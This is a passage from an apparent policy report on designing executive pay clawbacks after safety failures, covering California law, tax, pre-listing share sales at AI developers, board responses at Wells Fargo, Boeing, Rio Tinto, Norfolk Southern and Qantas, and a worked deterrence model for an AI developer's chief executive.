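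The most promising approach is to make the pay conditional, so that the executive has not fully earned it when she receives it. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023) describes a sales commission case, *Sciborski v. Pacific Bell Directory* (2012), in which the employer could not simply declare a commission unearned and deduct it from wages. But an employer may pay a commission as an advance and recover it if the employee doesn't meet agreed conditions. Those conditions must be clear, generally in writing, and related to the sale, and they cannot merely shift the employer's business costs to the employee.

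By analogy, the chemicals company could pay a bonus as an advance that the chief executive earns only if no serious safety failure linked to her decisions comes to light within four years. A no-fault trigger would be harder to defend, since it could look like making her pay for the company's accidents. Sales commissions differ greatly from executive bonuses, so the analogy is an argument a company's lawyers could make, not settled law. Unvested shares are safer because the company has not yet paid them.

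Federal law might override section 221 where the accounting clawback applies. The SEC did not address the question when it proposed the rule in 2015, an omission that JD Supra's *What the SEC Pretermitted in Proposing* criticized. National Law Review's *Claw Backs and Preemption* raised the question again when the SEC reopened the proposal for comment. A company that adopts a safety clawback voluntarily has a weaker argument that federal law overrides section 221, because no federal rule requires it to recover the pay.

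Since 1 January 2026 a second California law, AB 692, has restricted contracts that make workers repay money when they leave. *New California Law Affects Payments to Executives That Are Subject to Repayment* (Gordon and Bernstein, 2026) explains that legislators wanted to stop employers from charging low-paid workers for their own training, but wrote the law broadly enough to cover executives. The law voids a new contract that requires an executive to return a $5 million signing payment in full if she leaves within three years. An exception lets employers recover a signing payment only if the amount owed shrinks in proportion to time served, over two years at most, and only if the executive chose to leave or was dismissed for misconduct.

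A safety clawback should therefore depend on the safety failure, whether or not the executive has left. Gordon and Bernstein also ask whether the law's ban on any "penalty" for leaving could stop a company from cancelling unvested shares when someone resigns. They think it extremely unlikely that legislators intended this. If a court read the law that way, the company would need a separate right to cancel the shares because of the safety failure.

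### Tax, severance and insurance

Tax makes clawback more expensive for the executive than malus. If she repays $600,000 on which she paid 40 percent tax, she ends up $240,000 worse off than if she had never received it, unless she gets the tax back. If the company cancels her RSUs before delivery, she generally avoids this loss because she has not yet paid income tax on them.

American employees who repay compensation may get tax relief under section 1341 of the tax code. The Tax Adviser's *Tax relief for executive compensation clawbacks under proposed Dodd-Frank rules* describes the section as an attempt to put the taxpayer where she would have been without the income. Bloomberg Government's *Mishandled Taxes on Employee Pay Clawbacks Are Tricky to Correct* lists several requirements, including that the repayment exceed $3,000. Wood LLP's *Giving Back* describes a harder test, that the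 employee included the pay in her income because she seemed to have an unrestricted right to it, and learned in a later year that she did not.

An accounting error fits that test well, because the executive was never due the excess. After an explosion, the tax authority could argue that she was entitled to the bonus when she received it and lost it only because of what happened later. A company could avoid the problem by claiming only the $360,000 she kept after tax, but it would then recover 40 percent less. If she still works there, they could agree to reduce her future pay instead. Wood notes that this doesn't work for former employees, who make up many of those facing repayment.

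Even without a broad release of claims, a severance agreement can put pay out of reach by accelerating the vesting of shares that the company could otherwise have cancelled. The company can instead keep the original vesting dates after an executive leaves, and pay severance in instalments that it may stop. However, the FSB reports that labour law in some jurisdictions requires employers to pay severance in full when the job ends.

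The American accounting rule's ban on indemnity does not cover safety clawbacks, so a safety policy needs its own ban, which should also stop the company from replacing the recovered pay with a new grant. Many American companies promise to pay their executives' legal costs, and unless that promise excludes clawback claims, the company could end up paying the lawyers on both sides. The policy can also forbid executives to insure themselves against recovery, as the British bank rules do.

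### Share sales before a listing

Before a company lists on an exchange, its employees usually have few chances to sell their shares. The company can create one by arranging a tender offer, in which investors buy employees' shares at a set price, or by buying the shares back itself. Once an employee has sold, the company can recover the money only by suing.

In October 2025 more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion. About 75 sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. The average was about $11 million per seller, and OpenAI had raised the limit from $10 million because investors wanted more shares, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*. Some sellers moved their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, which commit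 the money to charity. A company would find it very hard to recover those shares.

OpenAI completed another share sale, of about $7 billion, in August 2026, according to Insider.gr's *Η OpenAI ολοκλήρωσε την πώληση μετοχών ύψους 7 δισ. ενόψει ενδεχόμενης IPO*. That sale and earlier ones, including a $1.5 billion sale in 2024, totaled about $15 billion while the company was still private. Employees had to hold their shares for at least two years before they could sell in the October 2025 sale. Such a waiting period helps a company recover pay only if it also has the right to take the shares back during that time.

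A private company can attach such a right when it allows a sale. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning, issued while it was still private, that any transfer its board had not approved was void. A board with that power could require executives to leave, say, a third of the proceeds in escrow for four years. A company that buys the shares itself could pay part of the price later. Darth Sahara's *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд* (2026) says OpenAI bought shares from its employees in August. The main obstacle is that the sales are meant to attract and keep staff. Anthropic's sale in February 2026, of up to $6 billion, was open to people with as little as 12 months' service, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*.

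Shares are much easier to sell once a company is listed. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, its seven founders sold nearly $2 billion of shares in the offering. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and another 35 percent after the first quarterly results. After that, most must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* calculates from the prospectus that insiders could sell roughly 1.6 billion shares in the first 76 days.

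Restrictions like these protect the share price and reduce insider trading, but they do not give a company any right to recover shares. Trading plans could even make recovery harder. If in March an executive scheduled a sale for May, and a serious failure came to light in April, the sale could go ahead while the committee was still choosing its investigators. A recovery policy should let the company stop such a sale.

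### What deferral costs

Executives value pay they will receive in four years, and might lose, less than cash today. Suppose the chief executive discounts deferred pay at 10 percent a year. To match $1 million now, the company would have to promise her $1.46 million in four years or $1.77 million in six. The 10 percent rate is invented, and the true rate will vary with her wealth and how likely she thinks the company is to take the pay back.

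The evidence that executives demand more pay in return for deferral is mostly testimony. Firms at the FSB's workshop said that putting variable pay at risk can force them to raise fixed pay, and that people may prefer employers without long deferral. They gave no figures, and they had an interest in lighter rules. If they are right, deferral partly defeats its purpose, because a clawback that covers only bonuses and shares cannot recover the added salary. The firms also warned that complex pay rules can discourage staff from reporting incidents that might cost them money.

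AI developers have been moving toward faster vesting, at least for new staff. In December 2025, OpenAI told employees that new hires would no longer wait six months for their first shares to vest (Nusca, 2025). xAI had shortened its wait that summer (HR Grapevine, 2025). OpenAI also expected to spend $6 billion on stock pay in 2025, nearly half of its projected revenue. Giving all its staff 10 percent more stock in return for longer deferral, had they demanded it, would have cost another $600 million. Deferring only the pay of the few executives who make the main safety decisions would cost far less.

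The right length of deferral depends on how long failures take to emerge, which is hard to predict. In an FSB survey, six jurisdictions rated deferral as highly challenging, largely because firms struggled to decide how much to defer and for how long. Three gave malus the same rating, but the survey counts one answer from the European Central Bank as five, so the gap could reflect a single supervisor's view. The PRA's analysis of British banks is better evidence, and on its figures a fourth year of deferral covers at least another fifth of bad outcomes. No comparable figures appear to exist for AI systems.

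## What boards have done under public pressure

Deferring pay lets a board withhold it later, but under a discretionary policy the board still has to decide to do so. One objection to leaving that decision to directors is that they may decide badly under public pressure. Directors facing hearings and headlines may let a chief executive keep most of her pay so that she leaves within days. They may also punish the best-known executives rather than those responsible. But it is also plausible that boards leave executives' pay alone until the public forces them to act.

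Five well-known companies provide some evidence. Staff at the bank Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The mining company Rio Tinto blew up ancient Aboriginal rock shelters. Boeing had two fatal crashes and later the door plug failure, Norfolk Southern had a train derailment, and the airline Qantas had a consumer scandal and then a data breach. Only the failures at Boeing and Norfolk Southern concern physical safety, but in all five cases the main harm was outside the company's financial statements, so the board had no formula for how much pay to recover.

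### Four measures of weakness

A recovery could be weak in four ways:

- Delay. The board takes a long time to cut pay after the failure becomes public.
- Share recovered. The board takes little of the pay it might have reached. Executives' pensions and old shareholdings make this hard to measure consistently.
- Seniority. The board takes pay from middle managers and spares the people at the top.
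- Later reversal. A court, a settlement or a new award gives the money back.

Showing that public pressure caused a weak result on these measures would require knowing what the same board would have done in private. Wells Fargo is the closest case, because its directors later described the pay decisions they had made before the scandal.

### Wells Fargo before and after the Senate hearing

For years, Wells Fargo set its branches sales targets so high that some employees opened accounts without customers' permission. The Los Angeles Times reported on the sales abuses in December 2013, and from February 2014 managers listed them for the board as a noteworthy risk. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), written by the bank's independent directors, describes three occasions on which the board's pay committee could have cut executives' pay over the abuses but did not.

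In February 2014 and February 2015, the heads of human resources and risk told the committee that it did not need to adjust pay, because the retail division was dealing with the problem. By February 2016 the Los Angeles City Attorney had sued the bank, and many directors thought Carrie Tolstedt was the wrong person to be running the division. The chief executive, John Stumpf, argued that the committee should treat all his senior executives alike. Several directors challenged him but gave way when he persisted. In July the bank announced that Tolstedt would retire at the end of the year.

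On 8 September 2016 Wells Fargo settled with the city and two federal regulators. Eight days later five senators asked whether it would claw back pay (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Senators Ask if Wells Fargo Will Use Clawback Provisions to Recover Bonuses*, 2016). Stumpf testified to the Senate on 20 September. The senators released the bank's reply that day, and *Senators Release Wells Fargo Answers on Executive Compensation* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2016) reproduces part of it. The bank said that its board had discretion to cancel Tolstedt's unpaid awards and would assess the facts. It did not commit to any action, and she was still eligible for a 2016 bonus.

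Five days after the hearing, the independent directors cancelled $19 million of Tolstedt's unvested shares and, with his agreement, $41 million of Stumpf's. Neither received a bonus for 2016. The directors also prepared to dismiss Tolstedt for cause (serious fault). They offered to withdraw the notice if she promised by 27 September not to exercise her options until their investigation ended, and she made that promise.

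The investigators conducted 100 interviews. In April 2017 Wells Fargo's directors cancelled Tolstedt's options, by then worth $47.3 million, and clawed back $28 million that the bank had paid Stumpf in March 2016. Eight other senior executives had already lost a total of $32 million in February. They included the heads of risk and human resources, whose departments had advised against cutting pay. Wells Fargo (2017) put the total at more than $180 million and called the measures "among the largest in corporate history".

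The board therefore went from cutting nothing to cutting $180 million. New information may explain some of the change, since the directors say they learned only from the September settlement that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over sales abuses. But by July their audit committee had seen figures that added up to 2,770 departures since the start of 2014, and the board still let Tolstedt retire on good terms. The report mentions no further discovery about the branches between the hearing and the cuts. However, Gandel (2016) reported that Stumpf told the senators the board had already met on the matter, so the hearing may only have hastened a decision that was under way.

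The 2013 article changed what managers reported to the board, but press coverage alone did not change anyone's pay for almost three years.

### Departures at Boeing and Rio Tinto

In late 2019, after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, offered to give up his bonus for the year. The chairman, David Calhoun, said this was Muilenburg's own suggestion. But Boeing had recently told employees that it would pay no bonuses for 2019, according to CBS News' *Boeing CEO Dennis Muilenburg said to decline his 2019 bonus*, so he might not have received one anyway.

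Boeing's board dismissed its CEO in December 2019. He received no severance and forfeited unvested shares worth $14.6 million, but left with stock and pension benefits worth $62.2 million and options worth another $18.5 million (Koenig and Krisher, 2020, *Former Boeing CEO gets $62.2 million but loses some benefits*). Fortune (2020) reported that the forfeited shares could have been worth as much as $31 million if Boeing had beaten its targets. Boeing said he had received the benefits "to which he was contractually entitled" (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Fired Boeing CEO will receive more than $60 million*). It thus treated the outcome as a matter of contract rather than a penalty for the crashes. Boeing adopted its safety clawback clause only in 2023.

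The clause was in force by the time of the door plug failure in January 2024. Calhoun, who had succeeded Muilenburg, asked the board not to give him a bonus for 2023, and it agreed. His pay for that year still came to $32.7 million, including about $30 million in stock, according to Fortune (2024). Declining a bonus differs from recovery because the executive decides what to give up, and the board does not have to find anyone at fault. In March 2024 Boeing announced that Calhoun would leave, as would its chairman and the head of its airliner division. The clause lets the board keep a recovery private, so outsiders cannot be sure that the board never used it.

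Rio Tinto's board chose to cut executives' pay, but public pressure then led to departures. In May 2020 the company blew up rock shelters at Juukan Gorge, in Western Australia, to expand an iron ore mine. It had legal permission, but the shelters were sacred to their traditional owners. The board's review, quoted in Mining Weekly (2020), found "no single root cause or error" and blamed a series of decisions over a long period.

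In August 2020, Rio Tinto's board cut the pay of the chief executive, Jean-Sébastien Jacques, by about £2.7 million. The company forecast that £1.7 million would come from his bonus and £1 million from shares granted to him in 2016. The heads of iron ore and corporate relations lost their bonuses. The board wanted Jacques to stay and lead the company's response, according to BloombergQuint's *Top Rio Tinto Executives Lose Bonuses After Aboriginal Site Blasts*. Toscano and Hastie (2020) reported in *Rio Tinto CEO, top executives resign amid cave blast crisis* that investors revolted and that, 18 days after the pay cuts, the company announced all three executives would leave.

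Although investors had succeeded in removing Jacques, the board still controlled the exit terms for all three executives. It classed them as eligible leavers, a status that generally lets departing executives keep unvested share awards. City AM's *Golden goodbye* quotes the board's reasons, including that the executives "did not deliberately cause the events to happen" and had done nothing unlawful or dishonest. Jacques's reported pay for 2020 was £13.3 million, up from £7.1 million, according to BusinessLIVE's *Rio Tinto execs forced to exit, but not without a small fortune* (2021). That figure includes awards that had not yet vested, so it overstates what he had received by then. Even so, the awards he kept may well have been worth more than the £2.7 million he lost.

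### Smaller cuts at Norfolk Southern and larger ones at Qantas

A Norfolk Southern freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. The total pay of the railroad's chief executive, Alan Shaw, rose from $9.8 million in 2022 to $13.4 million in 2023 (Lee, 2024, *A year after East Palestine wreck, railroad CEO gets a big pay raise*). Part of the increase reflects a promotion, since 2023 was his first full year in the job, according to Fox Business' *Norfolk Southern CEO received major pay boost despite East Palestine derailment*.

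Ancora, an investment firm that wanted Shaw removed, complained that the board should have cut executives' pay. Norfolk Southern replied that it had reduced the incentive payout for 2023, according to Trains, a railroad magazine. Norfolk Southern (2025) later told investors that, after shareholders objected, the committee counted the financial cost of the derailment when it calculated executive pay for 2024. Presumably it had left out at least some of that cost the year before. The change lowered the results used to set pay for 2024, but it did not recover anything executives had already received.

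In September 2024, 19 months after the derailment, Norfolk Southern's board fired Shaw for a relationship with the company's chief legal officer, according to ABC News' *Norfolk Southern sets salary and bonus for newly promoted CEO*. By then the company's clawback policy covered misconduct and behaviour that damages its reputation, and it was unclear, according to Fortune (2024), whether the company would try to recover his earlier pay. Such a policy is easier to apply to a forbidden relationship than to a derailment, because the board does not have to work out which executive was responsible.

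Qantas cut executive pay by much more. In August 2023, Australia's competition regulator accused the airline of selling tickets for flights it had already cancelled. The chief executive, Alan Joyce, left early the next month. The board cut senior managers' bonuses by 20 percent, withheld Joyce's, and commissioned a review of how it and management had run the company. According to Travel Weekly, the review found mistakes by both but no deliberate wrongdoing.

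In August 2024 the Qantas board increased the bonus cut to 33 percent, which cost Joyce about A$900,000, and took back shares worth A$8.36 million. Qantas (2024) put the bonus cuts for all the affected executives, including Joyce, at about A$4.1 million. The Market Online (2024) explains that his shares had vested a year earlier but the company was still holding them. Taking them was therefore a clawback, but Qantas did not have to sue to get them. Joyce kept about A$14.3 million of his pay for 2023, according to *Qantas cuts former CEO’s pay by $9.3 million* (2024). Capital Brief's *Qantas exec bonuses slashed $800,000 following cyber breach* reported that he also received a final share award worth A$3.8 million in 2025.

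On 30 June 2025 Qantas detected a cyberattack that exposed the records of about six million customers. By early September it had cut A$250,000 from the pay of its new chief executive, Vanessa Hudson, and A$550,000 from that of five other executives. The company reduced their bonuses by 15 percentage points, Information Age reported. Hudson's total pay still rose from A$4.38 million to A$6.31 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Qantas CEO, Top Executives Lose $522,000 in Pay for Cyberattack* (2025). RTÉ reported that Qantas acknowledged the investigations might not finish for some time, but said it was important to settle the effect on pay that year.

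### What the boards took

The table counts cuts to a current bonus together with malus, because in both cases the company had not yet handed over the money.

| Executive and date of decision | Bonus cut or malus | Clawback | Declined voluntarily | Kept on exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stumpf, Wells Fargo, September 2016 and April 2017 | $41 million and his 2016 bonus | $28 million | None | Over $80 million in stock and a $22.7 million pension |
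| Tolstedt, Wells Fargo, September 2016 and April 2017 | $19 million and her 2016 bonus | $47.3 million in vested options | None | Shares worth $43.6 million |
| Eight others, Wells Fargo, February 2017 | $32 million | None | None | Still employed |
| Muilenburg, Boeing, January 2020 | $14.6 million | None announced | His 2019 bonus | Up to $80.7 million |
| Calhoun, Boeing, early 2024 | None announced | None announced | His 2023 bonus | Not directly comparable: 2023 pay was $32.7 million |
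| Jacques, Rio Tinto, August 2020 | £2.7 million | None announced | None | Reported 2020 pay of £13.3 million |
| Shaw, Norfolk Southern, for 2023 | Smaller payout, amount unclear | None announced | None | Undecided when he left in 2024 |
| Joyce, Qantas, August 2024 | A$900,000 | A$8.36 million | None | A$14.3 million for 2023, then A$3.8 million in shares |
| Hudson, Qantas, September 2025 | A$250,000 | None | None | Still employed |

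Some entries could go in a different column. Stumpf agreed to give up his unvested shares, but five days after senators berated him. According to Fox Business' *Boeing's fmr. CEO Muilenburg denied millions in severance but keeping millions*, Boeing's board confirmed that Muilenburg would get no bonus for 2019, so his offer may have made no difference.

Boards under strong pressure usually acted within a few months. Wells Fargo cancelled its first awards 17 days after the settlement, Qantas responded to the data breach within about ten weeks, and Rio Tinto took three months. Boeing took longer, announcing Muilenburg's exit terms ten months after the second crash. Wells Fargo's board had known of the bank's sales problem for more than two and a half years before the scandal broke nationally, and had not cut pay in that time.

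Boards that act quickly do not always recover more pay. Qantas made its largest pay cut after an 11-month review and its smallest within ten weeks. Wells Fargo avoided having to choose between speed and size by taking unvested shares at once, freezing Tolstedt's options and deciding about them after the investigation.

The share of pay that each executive lost varied widely.

| Executive | Share lost | Pay included in the calculation |
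|---|---|---|
| Tolstedt | 55 percent | Shares, options and unvested awards, at September 2016 prices |
| Stumpf | At most 40 percent | Amounts taken, plus the stock and pension he kept |
| Joyce | 39 percent | Amounts taken, plus what he kept of his 2023 pay |
| Jacques | 17 percent | Amount taken, plus his reported 2020 pay |
| Muilenburg | 15 percent | Unvested shares lost, plus the stock, options and pension he kept |
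| Hudson | 4 percent | Amount taken, plus her 2025 pay |

These percentages are rough guides. Stumpf and Muilenburg had each spent more than 30 years at their companies, so much of what they kept had little to do with the failure. The figures for Stumpf's stock, pension and losses come from the bank and a calculation that the Los Angeles Times (2020) published. Hudson's 4 percent would be 11 percent if calculated on her annual bonus alone, which was A$2.04 million after the cut, according to the South China Morning Post's *Australia’s Qantas Airways penalises CEO over data breach with bonus cut*.

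Most of the money came from pay that the companies still controlled. Tolstedt had not exercised her options, and Qantas was still holding Joyce's shares. The $28 million from Stumpf appears to be the only amount in the table that a company recovered after paying it out. When Stumpf left in October 2016, he still had about $134 million in shares, deferred pay and pension, according to Fortune (2016). A determined board could therefore have tried to recover more, though it would have needed grounds for taking pay from earlier years.

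Senators had said Tolstedt's pay exceeded $100 million. Melby and Onaran (2016), in *Clawing back bankers' pay at Wells Fargo harder than it looks*, predicted that the senators would get less than they wanted. The prediction was correct, but the board still took about $66 million from her.

The Wells Fargo case contradicts the claim that pressure weakens recovery, at least in terms of the seniority of those who lost pay. Before the scandal, thousands of branch employees lost their jobs while the executives above them lost no pay over the abuses. After the hearing, the chief executive and most of his senior colleagues lost pay. The other boards also cut their chief executive's pay or accepted an offer to give up a bonus.

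There is less evidence on whether clawbacks are later reversed. Tim Sloan, who succeeded Stumpf, sued Wells Fargo in 2023 over a $15 million stock award it had cancelled. According to Fortune (2023), he alleged that the bank had acted unlawfully and made him a scapegoat. If he won or settled, the bank might have to restore part of the award. Pressure can reverse a board's decision, as when OpenAI reinstated Sam Altman days after dismissing him in 2023, but that dispute was about his job, not recovering pay.

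### Forced action, quick exits and scapegoats

The simplest explanation is that pressure forces boards to act. It fits the timing at Wells Fargo and Norfolk Southern's decision to count the derailment's costs after shareholders complained. At Rio Tinto, pressure clearly changed the outcome, but the executives lost their jobs instead of more of their pay. All the boards were also learning more about the failures as the pressure grew, which would have given them reason to act anyway.

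A second possibility is that a board under pressure arranges a quick exit and leaves the executive's pay intact. The departures of Muilenburg and Jacques fit this best. But Tolstedt's planned retirement was the same kind of exit, and the board accepted it before the scandal became national news. Public pressure then helped undo it. Boards also seem to do this without public pressure, since Christensen and colleagues found signs of it after accounting restatements, most of which presumably attracted little attention.

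Leaving does not always protect an executive's pay. Qantas took Joyce's shares 11 months after he left, which it could do because it still held them and had the power to take them back. Jacques kept his unvested awards because his board chose to class him as an eligible leaver. Investors who demand a resignation should therefore ask about exit terms at the same time, since a board can meet the demand and still give the executive generous terms.

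Wells Fargo's directors dismissed two regional managers, from Los Angeles and Arizona, whom few outsiders would have known. They treated other leaders in the same division differently because those leaders had tried in good faith to raise concerns about the sales targets. This is some evidence against the remaining possibility, that pressure makes boards punish the most visible person.

Sloan's case suggests the opposite. The directors' report concluded that he had little direct involvement in the sales abuses before late 2015, yet the bank later cancelled his $15 million award. By then he had also run the bank's response to the scandal and could have lost the award for that, so the cancellation does not show that he was a scapegoat. His own complaint is not neutral evidence either. At Rio Tinto the review found no single error, so it is difficult to say whether the board chose the right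 three people. Qantas avoided singling out Hudson in 2025 by spreading the cut across the whole executive team.

### The refusals that nobody sees

These cases are famous because the failures were severe, the public response was intense, or both, so they are a biased sample of what boards do. Suppose 100 companies have serious failures over a decade. Ten become national scandals, and boards cut pay in eight of them. Among the other 90, boards might cut pay in nine cases or in 72. Cuts would be eight times as common after a scandal if the number is nine, but equally common if it is 72. Studying only the ten scandals would not show whether publicity affects how often boards cut pay.

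A board's refusal to cut pay can easily stay hidden. Wells Fargo's pay committee declined to cut executives' pay in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the public learned the details only because a scandal led the directors to publish an investigation. If the abuses had stayed a local story, those decisions would probably still be private. Other companies have presumably made similar decisions that will never become public.

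Unannounced recoveries are also missing, because a policy like Boeing's does not require the board to disclose them. The bias could therefore run in either direction, although Christensen and colleagues found few recoveries, which suggests that more refusals than recoveries are missing. This is weak evidence, because they studied restatements rather than safety failures and would also have missed recoveries that companies kept private.

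Guerdon Associates' Australian sample does not solve the problem, because it leaves out boards that changed nothing after similar deaths.

A better study would take its cases from a source that does not depend on press coverage, such as a safety regulator's list of fatal accidents. It would record how much attention each accident received and what happened to executives' pay, then compare accidents with similar death tolls. Even then, the more heavily covered accidents might involve worse management. Researchers could reduce that problem by comparing accidents on busy news days with accidents on quiet ones, since a company does not control what else is in the news. They would also need boards to disclose decisions not to claw back pay, which few rules require.

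Without that evidence, the claim that public pressure generally weakens discretionary recovery is not well supported. Wells Fargo is the only one of these companies where the board's earlier refusals are visible, and recovery there became much stronger under pressure. The cases better support the narrower claim that pressure can force out a chief executive without recovering much of what the company has already paid. But most companies find it hard to recover money they have paid out even without public pressure, so pressure may not be the reason they recover so little.

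## Which design changes what executives do

Boards' decisions after past failures give executives some idea of what they would lose after the next one. That matters because a clawback prevents harm only if it changes a decision made before the failure, such as whether to postpone replacing a valve. Nobody seems to have measured whether safety clawbacks change such decisions, so the case for one design over another rests on economic theory and on studies of clawbacks for false accounts.

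### Rules and standards

Lawmakers face a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, while a ban on careless driving is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what counted as careless. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that a rule takes more work to write, since someone has to decide in advance what is acceptable. A standard takes more work to apply, and people have to guess how a court will apply it to them. If a rule is easier to understand, people are more likely to act on it. A chief executive needs no help to understand a trigger that applies when anyone dies at a company site, but she might still be unsure what counts as negligent supervision after paying a lawyer to explain it.

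A detailed rule is worth writing if the company will use it often, such as a mining company's rule that deducts executive pay for deaths. A new kind of accident may happen once or never, so writing a separate rule for every possibility would be wasteful.

Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. Rules and standards can each be simple or complicated. So when a fixed trigger treats the finance chief and the operations chief alike, the fault is that the trigger is too simple, not that the company set it in advance.

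### The temptation to forgive

Clawbacks can create what economists call a time-inconsistency problem. Before an accident, a board wants its executives to believe that it will take back their pay if one happens. Afterwards, recovering the pay cannot undo the harm. Suppose the board could recover $6 million from the chief executive but would spend $1 million on lawyers, and expects losing her to cost the company $8 million. The company would be $3 million better off letting her keep the pay. If she can work this out in advance, the policy will not deter her, even if the directors fully intended to enforce it when they adopted it.

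Fixed triggers are meant to remove the board's choice over whether to recover pay, but few companies gave up that choice voluntarily. Fried and Shilon (2011), in *Excess-Pay Clawbacks*, examined the policies that S&P 500 companies had adopted by 2010. Only a small fraction required directors to recover excess pay, meaning pay that resulted from an error in the figures used to calculate it. In a summary of the paper, Fried (2011) writes that directors frequently used their discretion to excuse executives from repayment. This is evidence about how directors behaved, and it does not show that executives at those companies took more risks.

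Oxford Law Blogs (2020) argues that any clawback needs to give someone a reason to start the recovery and see it through. Stock exchanges enforce the accounting rule, but they don't enforce a safety trigger that a company writes for itself, and its board could amend the policy the week after an explosion. The trigger is therefore fixed only to the extent that the board's power to change it is limited, for example by requiring a shareholder vote on any amendment.

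A board is less tempted to forgive the chief executive if it has other executives to deter. They will notice if it lets the chief executive keep everything, and a board that expects to deal with them for years may decide that its credibility is worth $3 million. This only works if the board lets the other executives find out what it did.

### Effort that nobody measures

Even a trigger that the board always enforces can misdirect executives. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Paying more for a measured task draws effort toward it and can draw effort away from the rest. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may drill pupils for the test and neglect what it leaves out. When the neglected work matters enough, the employer does better to pay a fixed wage, even if it can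 measure the other work well.

Profit is usually the easiest part of an executive's work to measure. A clawback triggered by deaths adds a second measure, but an executive may still lose no pay over slow chemical leaks and near misses. The company could widen the trigger to include these. It could also reduce the reward for profit, which would give her less reason to neglect everything else.

### What an early release costs the executive

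Suppose the chief executive of an invented AI developer can release a model before its safety tests finish. Releasing it early earns her an extra $500,000 and raises the chance of a serious incident by 5 percentage points. The company could recover up to $12 million of her pay. The early release costs her, on average:

Expected loss = added chance of an incident × share of incidents covered × average share of pay recovered × pay exposed

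In this example, an executive has $12 million of pay exposed to clawback and a 5 percent chance of a serious incident. A fixed trigger covers 60 percent of serious incidents and recovers 90 percent of the exposed pay, so her expected loss is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.9 × $12 million, or $324,000. A discretionary policy covers every serious incident, but the board uses it only a quarter of the time and then recovers half the exposed pay. That averages 12.5 percent of the exposed pay per incident, so her expected loss is 0.05 × 0.125 × $12 million, or $75,000.

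If she cares only about money, neither policy deters her, because each costs her less than the $500,000 she gains by releasing early. To cancel that gain, the company would need to put about $18.5 million of her pay at risk under the trigger, or $80 million under discretion. Even a policy that covered every incident and collected everything would require $10 million, 20 times her gain, because releasing early causes an extra incident only one time in 20.

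A safety clawback therefore has to take far more than the executive earned from the shortcut. If the company recovered only the $500,000, treating it as an overpayment as the accounting rule does, the early release would cost her at most $25,000 on average.

The company could deter her without exposing more pay. If it cut her gain from the early release from $500,000 to $300,000, the trigger would deter her with the same $12 million exposed. It could also penalise the decision itself, whether or not an incident follows. If it detected and punished an early release 90 percent of the time, a penalty of about $556,000 would cancel a $500,000 gain. This is a strong argument for a procedural trigger, provided she cannot rewrite the testing procedure.

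These figures leave out her attitude to risk. Under the trigger she faces an extra 3 percent chance of losing $10.8 million, and most people would give up more than $324,000 to avoid that. She might also lose her job and reputation after an incident, which would deter her under either policy. But an executive who is confident in her model may think that releasing it early adds only 1 percentage point of risk. She would then expect the trigger to cost her about $65,000.

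### When discretion deters more

In this example, the fixed trigger deters executives more than board discretion does, under the assumptions that the board is reluctant to claw back pay and that the trigger covers most incidents. Changing either assumption can reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Expected loss under the fixed trigger | Expected loss under discretion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $324,000 | $75,000 |
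| The trigger covers only 10 percent of incidents | $54,000 | $75,000 |
| The board acts three times in four and takes 80 percent of the pay | $324,000 | $360,000 |
| The board acts only if she released early | $324,000 | $225,000 |
| The board acts only if she released early, but then three times in four, and takes 80 percent | $324,000 | $1.08 million |

If the board stays as reluctant as in the original example, discretion deters more than a fixed trigger once the trigger covers less than about 14 percent of incidents. That could easily happen with a new technology, where the drafter has little idea which failures to list. If the trigger still covers 60 percent of incidents, discretion deters more only if the board recovers more than 54 percent of the exposed pay on average. Among the well-known cases, only Wells Fargo's treatment of Carrie Tolstedt came close to that.

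The last two rows of the table also assume that a model has a 10 percent chance of causing a serious incident even if she waits for the tests, and 15 percent if she doesn't. A no-fault trigger costs her $648,000 on average if she waits and $972,000 if she releases early. Only the $324,000 difference affects her decision. If the board spares executives who waited, however, releasing early puts her pay at risk in every incident, including those that would have happened anyway. The board then needs to recover only 28 percent of the $12 million on average to deter her.

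This is the best argument for discretion, but it requires directors to judge fault accurately. If directors, knowing how badly things turned out, blame careful executives too, waiting for the tests no longer protects an executive's pay, and the advantage of discretion shrinks. It also shrinks if executives doubt that directors will act at all.

The company could use the trigger for the 60 percent of incidents it covers and discretion for the rest. If the board is reluctant to recover pay and applies the same policy to careful and careless executives, the executive's expected loss would be $354,000, only slightly more than under the trigger alone. The loss would be smaller if directors took the absence of a trigger as a reason to recover nothing.

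### What happened when companies adopted clawbacks

Many American companies adopted clawbacks before the accounting rule required them, often with broader terms than the rule's, according to *Clawback Provisions that Go Beyond SEC Requirements are Prevalent Among Large-Cap Companies* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024). This let researchers compare companies that had a clawback with similar ones that did not.

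deHaan, Hodge and Shevlin (2013), in *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, compared how the two groups changed over time. After companies adopted clawbacks, they misstated their accounts less often, and investors treated their reported profits as more informative. HKUST (2012), a university in Hong Kong, describes similar results from another study, whose authors argued that clawbacks led to real improvements and were not just a signal from companies that were already careful. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Do Clawback Adoptions Influence Capital Investments?* (2017) lists other benefits that researchers have reported, including lower audit fees and cheaper loans.

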